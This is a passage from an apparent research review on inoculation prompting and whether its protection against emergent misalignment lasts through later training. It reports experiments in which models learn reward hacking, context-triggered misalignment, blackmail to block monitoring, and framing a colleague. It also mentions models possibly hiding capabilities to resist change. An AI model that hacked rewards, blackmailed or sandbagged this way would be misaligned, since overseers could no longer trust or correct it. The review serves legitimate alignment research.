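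The resulting models were tested on eight open-ended questions, with and without a coding prompt. The coding prompt was an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. It contained no harmful request, but it resembled the tasks in the insecure-code data.

After training on 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that prompt. The team sampled 100 answers per question from each of three training runs, or 2,400 in all, so these rates amount to roughly ten misaligned answers with the coding prompt and one without it.

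Other results make the finding more credible than those ten answers alone. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 harmless examples, and in a repeat of the experiment that used harmless data from Alpaca. Other coding cues, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also brought out more misalignment than the plain questions did.

The later training on harmless data still removed most of the misalignment that coding prompts can trigger. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmless conversations into the insecure code instead of adding them afterward. When 20 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time with the coding prompt, even though it looked well behaved without the prompt. Harmless data therefore seem to work much better when added afterward than when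 mixed in, though the two experiments may have used different amounts of data.

The remaining misalignment can be much larger in a more realistic pipeline. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had become misaligned by learning to reward hack. The training used chat-like prompts, and misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained on tests where the model worked as an agent.

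Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad data changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies that depend on context. Later training on harmless conversation can correct the general tendencies but leave some of the context-dependent ones in place, probably because it contains few prompts from those contexts.

If this is right, an inoculated model's trigger could survive a long stage of training on harmless data, since ordinary training data would almost never contain the inoculation prompt. But the partial improvement after 200 Alpaca examples suggests that harmless training has some effect on the trigger.

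### When harmless data strengthen a trigger

Mixing harmless data with the inoculated examples can also make an inoculation prompt a stronger trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking in low-stakes tasks. The inoculation prompt said that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. In some versions, they replaced most of the hacks with harmless examples with an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, and hacks made up 20 percent of each mixture in the table.

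| Harmless data in the training set | Misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None, only inoculated hacks | 6.7 percent |
| The original model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7 percent |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 9.7 percent |
| CodeAlpaca (coding instructions) | 8.8 percent |
| Open-Platypus (science and logic questions) | 7.6 percent |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 6.0 percent |

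The untrained model scored 4.3 percent with the same prompt, so a model trained only on inoculated hacks looked almost unaffected. A model trained on a fifth as many hacks plus closely matched harmless examples was misaligned more than twice as often. This mixture's rate was only 4.5 percent with the ordinary assistant prompt, but it rose to 9.5 percent with a somewhat similar prompt the model had never seen. The team reports the most misaligned checkpoint of each run and used three runs per mixture, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

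Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by what the model learns to associate with hacking. If every training example is a hack and has the same prompt, the model could associate hacking with either the task or the prompt. Harmless answers to similar tasks, without the prompt, rule out the task and leave the prompt as the best predictor of hacking.

They express this idea in a simple regression model:

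L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here L is the share of the bad trait that appears when the trigger occurs in an unrelated conversation. The training set has nₚ bad examples with the trigger and n_c harmless examples without it, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the harmless tasks resemble the bad ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The constant a is assumed to be much smaller than c, so training links the trait to the task unless harmless examples show otherwise.

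The team's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values and 5,000 bad examples, L is 0.03 without harmless examples. Adding 100,000 closely matched harmless examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

The effect can be large. In one experiment, training Qwen3-8B to give outdated bird names to a user called Michael made it answer 8.1 percent of his other questions like someone from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names raised that share to 71.9 percent.

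In all of these experiments, the model saw the harmless and bad examples in the same stage. Clarke and colleagues did not test training in sequence, but the regression model suggests that a separate harmless stage would be safer. Harmless examples alone would weaken the link between the task and the trait, but they would not strengthen the link between the trigger and the trait, because none of them would pair the two. By the same reasoning, the risk could return if the later stage repeated some of the inoculated data, for example to preserve skills from the protected stage.

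Their result also suggests that a model entering the later stage in practice could have a stronger trigger than the models in many inoculation experiments. Those experiments use only bad examples, while a real protected stage would probably mix inoculated hacks with similar, honest work. That would leave more for later training to remove.

### Has the behavior gone, or has its trigger narrowed?

A low misalignment rate without the training prompt is not enough to tell whether later training on harmless data removed the behavior or left the model still able to produce it when a trigger is present. The table illustrates this with invented percentages for an inoculated model. "Similar prompts" are paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and other cues from the training data.

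| Model | No prompt | Inoculation prompt | Similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any of this training | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Inoculated model, before the harmless stage | 3 | 35 | 20 |
| Afterward, if the behavior is gone | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Afterward, if the trigger has narrowed | 1 | 35 | 4 |
| Afterward, if the trigger is unchanged | 1 | 35 | 20 |

The last three models score the same on a clean evaluation. A wrapped evaluation, which restores the inoculation prompt, distinguishes the first of them from the other two. Testing with prompts similar to the inoculation prompt then shows whether the trigger has narrowed. The same tests are needed on the original model for comparison.

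A developer who used inoculation knows one likely trigger to test. Testing is harder when the misalignment came from data that nobody inoculated, because the developer may not know which cues to try. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

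The evaluation also needs enough answers to detect rare misalignment. If the true rate of misaligned answers under a trigger is 0.41 percent, as it was for GPT-4o with the coding prompt, a test with 100 answers will find none about two times in three. The test needs about 730 answers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

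## Can a model be inoculated before reinforcement learning that nobody modifies?

Ideally, developers could protect a model once, before it encounters a flawed reward, and then leave its later training unchanged. This approach failed in its most direct test. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then let it learn to hack without an inoculation prompt. It became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

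### Why protect a model in advance?

To use inoculation prompting or recontextualization, a developer has to know which training stage has a flawed reward and control the prompts in that stage. Neither is possible when someone else continues to train a released model. Advance inoculation would change the model before that training, so that it might still learn to hack the reward but would not become broadly misaligned as a result.

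Jose and Stastny give two further reasons to want this. Documents can convey beliefs too detailed to fit in a prompt. More capable models may also resist later attempts to change them, for example by hiding what they can do, so protection already in place would be valuable.

The changed-meaning account of inoculation suggests that a model could be inoculated before unmodified reinforcement learning. If a prompt protects a model by stating that hacking is acceptable, a model that already believes this should not need the prompt. Synthetic document fine-tuning seemed a promising way to install the belief. According to Jose and Stastny, Slocum and colleagues had found in 2025 that beliefs installed this way affect behavior in related situations, withstand adversarial prompting and often look like real knowledge inside the network.

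### Installing the belief

Jose and Stastny first had a Claude model help describe a fictional world in which AI developers come to see reward hacking as useful. Other Claude models turned this description into about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens. One is a magazine essay dated 2035 about the "Cooperative Debugging Paradigm," in which AI systems find loopholes in their instructions and developers fix them. Jose and Stastny then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary pretraining text.

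They then tested whether the model had adopted the belief by asking it direct questions and giving it tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. They also told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue against the belief for four turns. In every category of test, the trained model expressed the belief significantly more often than the original Llama.

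The team also showed the model examples of reward hacking from the reinforcement learning runs and asked whether they reflected good AI behavior. It rated them more favorably than the original model did. On average, its ratings were also more favorable than those the original model gave when a prompt told it that its only goal was to pass the grading script. By these measures, the documents changed the model's stated view of hacking more than an inoculation prompt does.

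### What happened when the model learned to hack

The reinforcement learning stage used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Its standard system prompt described two possible hacks, with examples, but did not indicate whether using them was acceptable. These descriptions make hacks easier to find than in most real training. The team ran this stage four times on the document-trained model and five times on the original. As a control, they also made a version of the problems without the loopholes.

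They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in multi-turn scenarios and a judge rates the tested model's conduct. The other two were the rates of misconduct in a scenario where the model could frame a colleague and one where it could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system.

After learning to hack, the document-trained models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The document-trained models were also worse, on average, on each of the ten component scores. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, the lowest possible for this comparison. This is good evidence that the documents made the outcome worse in this setup, but the size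 of the effect is less certain with so few runs.

Some of the gap existed before reinforcement learning. Training on the documents alone raised misconduct in the blackmail scenario from about zero to about 90 percent, which adds roughly 0.09 to the overall score. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and note that critics consider this kind of scenario unrealistic. Mixing in more ordinary text did not help, even when it made up 99 percent of the training documents. The table leaves out the blackmail scenario.

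| Model and coding problems | Before reinforcement learning | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, exploitable problems | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Document-trained, exploitable problems | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |
| Document-trained, problems without loopholes | 0.298 | 0.334 | +0.036 |

Without the blackmail scenario, the two models started at much closer levels of misalignment, but learning to hack increased misalignment about four times as much in the document-trained model. Reinforcement learning without loopholes accounts for only a small part of that increase. The difference between the two groups of hacking models is still statistically significant (p = 0.016).

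The document-trained model also learned to hack sooner, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The extra time spent hacking probably does not explain its greater misalignment, because a model learns almost nothing more from the reward once all its answers are hacks. Misalignment also stayed flat from that point to the end of training.

### Why did a prompt work when the documents did not?

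In the same environment, inoculation prompts used during reinforcement learning did protect the original Llama, as described earlier. Jose and Stastny tested two of these prompts. One was about the grading script and described its instruction as "an unusual request," and the other asked for hacking and described it as aligned behavior. Misalignment in this environment can therefore be prevented, even though the documents failed to prevent it.

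The prompts also helped the document-trained model, but the one about the grading script worked unreliably. This is surprising because that prompt agrees with what the documents had taught. The result also means a failed attempt at advance inoculation could make a later inoculation prompt less reliable.

Developers remove a prompt after training, but a belief installed by documents remains during use. If inoculation works partly through conditionalization, documents alone should therefore protect less well. Jose and Stastny did not test this inference.

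The content of the documents may matter too. The 2035 essay praises AI systems that find loopholes and tell their developers about them. In the coding environment, a hack earned reward whether or not the model reported it. A model that had learned the essay's ideal could treat an unreported hack as a violation of it. The model rated its own hacks favorably, which is evidence against this explanation, but those ratings may not reflect how it generalizes from the hacks.

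### New associations and existing ones

Jose and Stastny also ran a positive control to check whether documents can influence what a model learns from later reinforcement learning. They wrote about 19,000 documents describing a world where AI systems that reward hack also tend to be consequentialists, judging actions by their outcomes. They trained Llama on these documents, then used the same coding problems to teach it to hack.

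The resulting models gave consequentialist reasons for their moral choices much more often than the original Llama. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning alone had a comparable effect. The model therefore kept the association through the documents stage and applied it when it learned to hack, even though nothing in the coding problems rewarded consequentialism.

Their explanation is that documents can create a new association that lasts through later training, but don't easily override one the model already has. Llama had no strong link between hacking and consequentialism before this experiment, but it had probably learned to link hacking with other kinds of misconduct from a far larger amount of pretraining text. They suspect the inoculation documents even strengthened that link.

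Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the distinction is not clean, because the inoculation documents also create a new association, between hacking and helpfulness. The two experiments also set different standards for success. The consequentialism documents only had to make a trait more common, while the inoculation documents had to prevent almost all of an unwanted effect, so a modest influence on later learning could meet the first standard but not the second.

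Another possible reason is that models often learn poorly from statements about what is false. Documents explaining that reward hacking is not a sign of misalignment still mention the two together many times. *Research note on negated reward hacking* describes an informal experiment with simpler facts, in which Qwen3-30B was trained on documents about coding hacks with added warnings that the information was false. The model still learned about the hacks, and in later reinforcement learning it hacked about as often as a model trained on the documents without warnings.

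### Would more or better documents help?

Jose and Stastny consider the limited scale of their document training the study's biggest weakness. They used 200 million tokens, which is more than earlier work needed to install a belief but far less than the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pretraining. They also trained only a small set of add-on weights, and changing all the model's weights might have a deeper effect. They point out that Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training, explicitly includes inoculation prompting, and that training at a company's scale may work better.

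Training on more documents does not always help, at least with a related method. O'Brien and colleagues trained all the weights of a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a special mode in which AI systems may misbehave, using between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice, with a prompt placing it in that mode, and tested it without the prompt. Protection was best at 300 million tokens, when 19 percent of answers on tests of broad misalignment were misaligned, compared with 26 percent at 1.8 billion tokens. The team suspects that with so much text, the examples of misbehavior start to outweigh the message that misbehavior belongs only in the special mode.

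Unlike Jose and Stastny's inoculation documents, these documents reduced the misalignment that the model learned later. In the main version of the experiment, broad misalignment was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for a model fine-tuned with the same prompt but without the documents. The prompt had little meaning without the documents. Tan and colleagues found the same in a smaller experiment, where a prompt that relied on an invented fact protected a model only after they taught the model that fact.

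But this method requires someone to put the right prompt into the later stage, so it does not protect a model from training that nobody modifies. The special mode was also not fully isolated. O'Brien and colleagues represented it with a new token that had no earlier meaning, but after the harmful fine-tuning, telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised broad misalignment from 17 to 37 percent. The same words had no effect before that fine-tuning.

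A second objection is that the documents were too general. They discussed reward hacking broadly, but the model later learned two specific coding tricks. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, Jose found that a prompt simply permitting hacks did little to prevent misalignment when a model was fine-tuned on subtle, realistic hacks. Jose suspects that the model needed more information to recognize which behavior was permitted. Documents about the exact hacks in the coding environment might therefore protect the model better.

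This objection is weaker here than it might be in other environments. The system prompt described both tricks and called them reward hacks, so the model could connect them to the documents. The general permission in the inoculation prompts was also enough to protect the original Llama once the prompt had named the hacks. Specific documents would still be worth testing, but a developer protecting a model in advance may not know which hacks the model will find.

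The third objection is that Jose and Stastny used only one model and one environment. Another model might associate hacking with misconduct more weakly, making the association easier to change. It might also connect the two so closely already that the documents could not strengthen the association.

*Research note on negated reward hacking* provides a little evidence from a second model. Documents about hacks made Qwen3-30B more likely to learn hacking. They also raised its average misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, from 0.023 to between 0.062 and 0.142, depending on the run. This fits Jose and Stastny's finding that such documents can do some harm by themselves. But the experiment had only two reinforcement learning runs per condition and found no clear link between hacking and broader misalignment. Its documents also described the hacks without presenting them as acceptable,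 so it does not repeat the test of advance inoculation.

### Which effects of early documents last?

Other researchers have trained models on documents at a similar stage, often called midtraining because it falls between pretraining and post-training. Their results are mixed, partly because they ask different questions. Some test whether good behavior lasts through ordinary later training. Advance inoculation must also change what a model learns from a reward that favors bad behavior.

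In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues found that training models on documents can steer what they learn later. According to Jose and Stastny, the documents linked two unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values, and training a model to show one trait then made it show the other as well. This supports the idea that new associations carry through later training, but Li and colleagues did not try to break an existing association.

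Khursheed, Sosis and Roger came closer to that in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-Tuning* (2026). Helpful-only training teaches a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and it can cause emergent misalignment. According to Jose and Stastny, Khursheed and colleagues tried to reduce this misalignment with synthetic documents and with chat examples based on a constitution, a written set of principles for the model. Adding the documents did not improve alignment, and models trained on both showed more conditional misalignment than models trained only on the chat examples.

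In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested models under both ordinary later training and exposure to bad data. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave one of them extra documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, that model chose the misaligned option in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 34 percent for a model without the extra documents.

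The benefit did not extend to harmful fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues trained their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all the models became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining version was consistently more resistant than the others. A model can therefore keep its good behavior through normal post-training and still have no extra protection against bad data. The test used supervised fine-tuning, but its result is consistent with what Jose and Stastny found for reinforcement learning.

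Two studies of training on documents based on Anthropic's constitution found that some improvements last through later ordinary training. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained 120-billion-parameter models on such documents. These models used blackmail in a test scenario 18.5 percentage points less often than a control model. The difference was 18.7 points after chat fine-tuning and 17.5 after further training on math problems. But chat fine-tuning erased the gains on tests that put the model under pressure or made its values conflict.

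*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on constitutional documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced a Claude model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvements from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning, and alignment continued to improve during it. Reinforcement learning therefore does not necessarily erase what a model learned from documents, though this result does not show that the documents would protect a model that had learned to hack.

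OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found much less lasting benefit. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. A third copy received neither set of documents. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

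The copies still differed as expected on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, and the one trained on good examples scored best. The two document-trained copies scored about the same on most tests of ordinary chat behavior. The average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly on tests where the model acted as an agent, including impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating.

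The copy trained on bad examples sometimes behaved better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made AI misconduct more prominent to the model, helping it learn better behavior from later reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny's documents made the outcome worse, perhaps by strengthening the link between hacking and misalignment. Jose and Stastny used a reward that favored hacking, whereas OpenAI's reinforcement learning was meant to teach reasoning. The same kind of early training could therefore help or harm a model depending on the reinforcement learning that follows.

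It is hard to tell from the published experiments why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results. The companies used different models and documents, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. But in both OpenAI's work and Jose and Stastny's, tests close to the content of the documents were misleadingly encouraging. A model's answers about hacking, or its choices in scenarios like those in the documents, may reveal little about how it will respond to a flawed reward.

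### Alignment pretraining combined with inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting and pretraining on good examples of AI behavior can still be useful together. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested two models pretrained on data chosen to encourage aligned behavior and one ordinary model. A strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment in all three, from 6.6–7.3 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent.

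The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference between groups is smaller than a chosen limit. The effect of inoculation differed by less than 3 percentage points between the specially pretrained models and the ordinary one, for all three prompt strengths. A 3-point limit is fairly wide when the unprotected rates are only about 7 percent. The nearly identical results with the strong prompt are better evidence that the two methods do not interfere with each other.

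The similar rates without inoculation also fit Tice and colleagues' finding that alignment pretraining does not prevent emergent misalignment. Nearly all the protection in this experiment came from the prompt, which was present while the models learned from the harmful data. The reported results include no training after that stage, so they show that the methods can work together, but not that inoculation survives later training.

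## Which methods make the protection last longer?

Researchers have proposed several additions and alternatives to inoculation prompting. For only two of them, consistency training and PEARL, have they published results from models that were then trained further, and those models had not been inoculated. Most of the other methods aim to reduce the number of prompts that can trigger the unwanted behavior, not to make the protection survive later training.

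### Training the model to ignore the inoculation prompt

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without some addition to the prompt. Gautam and colleagues used it to repair inoculated models. They collected 200 answers that an inoculated model gave without a system prompt, then fine-tuned the model for one pass to give those same answers with the inoculation prompt added to the questions.

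On the sports data, misalignment measured with the inoculation prompt put back fell from 28.9–40.4 percent to near zero in all three models. Without the prompt, it stayed near zero. Results were similar for financial and medical advice. Fine-tuning on 200 everyday instructions had only a partial effect.

The repair also worked on prompts the models had not been trained to ignore. On the sports data, paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and personas such as a professional athlete produced at most 3 percent misaligned answers. On the medical and financial data, the only notable exception was the strongest "malicious, evil" prompt, which can make even an untrained model misbehave.

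The repair can only be as good as the answers it copies. In one version, the team kept only the roughly 126 answers that scored well enough for alignment and coherence, and the results were much the same. If re-exposure had already spread the misbehavior to ordinary prompts, the repair could copy that misbehavior too. Gautam and Shah suggest applying the repair immediately after inoculation.

Gautam and colleagues do not report training the repaired models further, so it is unknown whether the trigger would start working again. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They studied models that change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four forms of consistency training,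 including the one Gautam and colleagues used, and then fine-tuned each model for 125 steps on harmless instructions.

In Gemma, the harmless training erased between 19 and 45 percent of the improvement, and the form used by Gautam and colleagues lost the least. But the original Gemma also followed hints more often after the same training. Once the team subtracted that increase, the remaining losses were no larger than the random variation between runs. The harmless training seems to have made the models follow hints more in general, without specifically undoing the repair.

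In the same study, however, consistency training weakened the hint's effect but left the mechanism behind it in use. A few attention heads, which are components that move information between parts of a text, carry a hint's influence to the answer. When Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they have without the hint, 60 to 91 percent of the remaining hint-induced errors disappeared, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent. If an inoculation trigger works similarly, a later training stage that rewards the misbehavior might restore it quickly.

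The position of the hint also mattered. Every training hint came at the start of the prompt. When the hint came at the end, two forms of consistency training removed less than a tenth of the hint-following, and the form used by Gautam and colleagues made Llama follow hints more than before. Varying the position during training made the repair work at the end too, but in Llama it halved the effect at the start. Gautam and colleagues trained their models to ignore the inoculation prompt as a system prompt, so the same words in a user's message might still act as a trigger.

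Correct hints also lost about as much influence as wrong ones. An inoculated model repaired this way might become less responsive to legitimate system prompts, so developers should also test for that.

### PEARL: practice at recovering from a bad start

PEARL, short for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, trains a misaligned model to recover after it has begun a bad answer. He and colleagues applied it to the model that insecure code had made broadly misaligned, in three phases:

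1. The misaligned model answers each of 500 safety-related questions 50 times. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers keep the clearly misaligned ones, about six per question on average.
2. The researchers can then fine-tune the model briefly on good answers. This phase is optional.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question from scratch. It also writes eight continuations from each of two bad openings, which are the first 1 to 40 tokens of a stored misaligned answer. The judge scores only the text that the model adds, and only that text affects the weights.

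PEARL uses the same advantage formula as GRPO but applies it separately to each starting point. In a made-up example, all the answers written from scratch score 0.9, so they contribute nothing to training because they all score the same. Four continuations of a bad opening score 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8, so their advantages are about +1.13, +0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. Training then favors the continuations that recovered from the bad opening.

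He and colleagues build on a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A partly repaired model rarely begins badly, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives it little practice at recovering. If later training makes bad openings common again, the old behavior can follow. In simplified form:

misalignment rate = chance of a bad opening × chance of failing to recover

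To use invented numbers again, if later training raises the chance of a bad opening to 20 percent, a model that fails to recover from 90 percent of bad openings gives misaligned answers 18 percent of the time, while a model that fails to recover from only 10 percent gives them 2 percent of the time.

PEARL kept broad misalignment below 2 percent throughout re-exposure, and training on harmless data barely changed it. To find out why, the team fine-tuned another copy of the model on bad openings followed by a fixed correction and a good answer. That copy's misalignment rose from 1.6 to 12.5 percent during re-exposure, so training on examples of recovery was not enough to make the protection last.

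Reinforcement learning without bad openings did much better than fine-tuning. With 24 answers per question, as in PEARL, misalignment reached only 1.5 percent by the end of re-exposure, compared with 0.12 percent for PEARL. Most of PEARL's advantage over fine-tuning therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning itself, with a smaller benefit from the bad openings. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning kept misalignment near or below 2 percent, which left PEARL little room to improve on that result.

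Plain fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL in one case, when He and colleagues trained the repaired versions of the hint-following Qwen3-4B on the cheating examples again. After 500 examples, both repaired models cheated about 7.5 percent of the time. After 2,000, the fine-tuned model cheated much less than the PEARL model.

The team suggests that fine-tuning did well because its examples showed the model exactly how to respond to a hint. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B received the same kind of examples and PEARL's protection still lasted longer on that model. After 2,000 examples, cheating reached 21.8 percent with PEARL and 35.5 percent with fine-tuning. The best method may depend on the model as well as on how specific the trigger is.

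Nobody has published a test of PEARL on an inoculated model. A developer could restore the inoculation prompt to collect misaligned answers, then use the openings of those answers in training, both with and without the prompt. The method would still need a judge that can recognize the misbehavior, and the training would cover only the kinds of failure the model happened to produce.

### Adapters and selective inoculation: fewer accidental triggers

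An inoculation adapter is a frozen set of add-on weights that supplies the unwanted trait during training, in place of a prompt. Riché and colleagues suggest that whatever the model still learns of the trait depends on the adapter, so it stops working once the developer removes the adapter.

Training the frozen adapter on unrelated conversations worked about as well as training it on examples matched to the task. The trait it is trained on matters more. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, and an adapter for an unrelated trait gave only some.

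Riché and colleagues looked for accidental triggers in three settings where inoculation prompting creates them. They tried negations of the inoculation prompt, prompts with the same structure or keywords, and prompts about the same subject. The basic adapter method added no triggers of these kinds. The team also had an AI model search for harmful behavior in 20 conversations with each trained model, then tested all the models on the most effective prompts. These prompts did not make the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model.

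The basic method also preserves less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting does. More complex versions learn when to weaken the frozen adapter, which preserves more of that trait but allows some triggers to work again. The averages across nine settings have wide margins of error, so the size of any overall advantage is uncertain.

Stratified inoculation prompting uses the inoculation prompt on only some examples. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) point out that if every example contains the prompt, the model gets no examples of how to behave without it. Their method gives varied ordinary prompts to examples that are almost certainly free of the unwanted trait and inoculates the rest.

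In an earlier online post with the same title, Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe a case where a model should learn to answer in French but not in capitals. They repeated 250 French answers with normal capitalization to make up 1,250 of the 5,000 training examples. The prompts for these answers included a request to be a supportive assistant, a fact about snow leopards, an instruction to use lowercase and a command to reject the inoculation prompt. The other 3,750 answers were in capitals and had the inoculation prompt.

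In all six settings of the full paper, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than with standard inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Broad misalignment was lower in all three settings with harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation prompt still attached helped less, so the varied prompts account for part of the benefit.

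When developers sort examples into bad and clean, treating a bad one as clean makes the unwanted trait spread, while inoculating a clean one does little harm. Inoculating is therefore the safer choice when they are unsure about an example.

The inoculation prompt itself still works as a trigger. It might even become a stronger one, since Clarke and colleagues found that harmless examples without the prompt can have that effect. Dymkiewicz and colleagues offer two ways to limit this:

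- In backdoor dilution, the developer replaces some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. Replacing up to half of them reduced the unwanted trait under that prompt roughly in proportion.
- In password-locked inoculation, the developer trains the model to show the trait mainly when the inoculation prompt also contains a rare word, which a company could remove from users' requests. In some settings, the word alone still brought out part of the trait.

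No one has published a test of whether the protection from adapters or stratified inoculation lasts through further training. Dymkiewicz and colleagues write in their post that survival through later reinforcement learning or other post-training is untested.

A model with one narrow trigger could still relearn the misbehavior quickly if it already knows how to produce it, while a model with many triggers could lose them all during harmless training. Narrower triggers might still help in later reinforcement learning, because fewer ordinary prompts would accidentally trigger a hack that a flawed reward could reinforce. This is an inference, which researchers could test by putting both kinds of model through the same later training.

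### Inoculating again in every risky stage

A developer who controls the later training stages and knows which are risky can inoculate again in each risky stage, so that the model is not re-exposed without protection. There is much more evidence about inoculation in the stage where it is applied than about whether its protection lasts through later stages without it.

Repeated inoculation could make misbehavior more common during reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with inoculation prompts began giving risky advice earlier than models prepared with documents about a special mode. Recontextualization might be a better choice, because the model writes its answers without a prompt that encourages the misbehavior.

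Repairing a model between stages could make it harder to inoculate again. An inoculation prompt usually works best when it strongly elicits the unwanted behavior before training, but consistency training teaches the model to ignore that prompt. PEARL could have a similar effect by making misbehavior harder to elicit in general.

The problem could be large under the formula from Wichers and colleagues. In the invented example with a strong request to hack, training raised hacking without the prompt by 8 points. If a repair had first reduced the prompted rate from 80 to 5 percent, the same training would have raised hacking without the prompt by 68 points, assuming the repair did not change k.

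If this reasoning is right, a developer should finish all the risky stages before repairing the model. When a risky stage has to follow a repair, an inoculation adapter might be an alternative, because it does not rely on a prompt to elicit the behavior.

### Adding a protective marker at deployment

Inference-time inoculation leaves the flawed reinforcement learning unchanged and adds a protective marker, such as a phrase or special token, to prompts when people use the model. After reinforcement learning, the developer closely checks the model's answers to a representative sample of the training tasks for hacks. The developer rewrites those answers to remove the hacks and any mention of cheating, then fine-tunes the model on them with the marker present. The marker is meant to suppress hacking while the model keeps its new skills.

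The person who proposed this idea ran a small test, fine-tuning a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 2,000 secure-code examples with a marker and varying numbers of insecure-code examples without one. The model became substantially misaligned when prompts lacked the marker, but much less so when they included it. The test did not teach the bad behavior in an earlier stage or include reinforcement learning, so it did not test the central claim.

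One critic doubted that the marker would work in hackable environments unlike those in the rewritten examples, because many features of a task might prompt a model to hack and the critic saw no practical way to cover them all. The proposer replied that a developer knows which tasks the reinforcement learning used and can sample from them, and that a few common cues, such as signs of grading, may cause most hacking. A preliminary follow-up experiment suggested that a marker can reduce conditional misalignment but not eliminate it.

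Removing the hacks may not be enough either, since MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model trained on answers with the hacking episodes removed still picked up some misalignment. Later training could also weaken the marker's effect, especially if its prompts leave the marker out. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can also leave it out.

### What the developer must know in advance

The methods differ in what they require and in whether the developer must control later training or use.

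| Method | What the developer needs | Evidence after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | The trigger prompt and good answers without it | Harmless training only, on models repaired for hint-following |
| PEARL | Misaligned answers and a judge that recognizes them | Harmless training and re-exposure, on uninoculated models |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples that show only the unwanted trait | None published |
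| Stratified inoculation | A prompt that elicits the trait and some reliably clean examples | None published |
| Repeated inoculation | Knowledge of every risky stage and control of its prompts | No direct comparison with a single inoculation |
| Inference-time inoculation | Representative tasks, reliable detection of hacks and control of prompts during use | None published |

Consistency training requires the least from a developer who has already used inoculation, because the developer knows the main trigger and can generate the training answers from the model itself. PEARL is a better fit when the misbehavior has no known trigger, as long as a judge can recognize it. If other people will train the model further, the developer can use any of the first four methods before release, but repeated inoculation would depend on those people's cooperation. None of the six methods would protect against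 misbehavior that nobody has identified.

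## What evidence would show that protection holds across a whole training pipeline?

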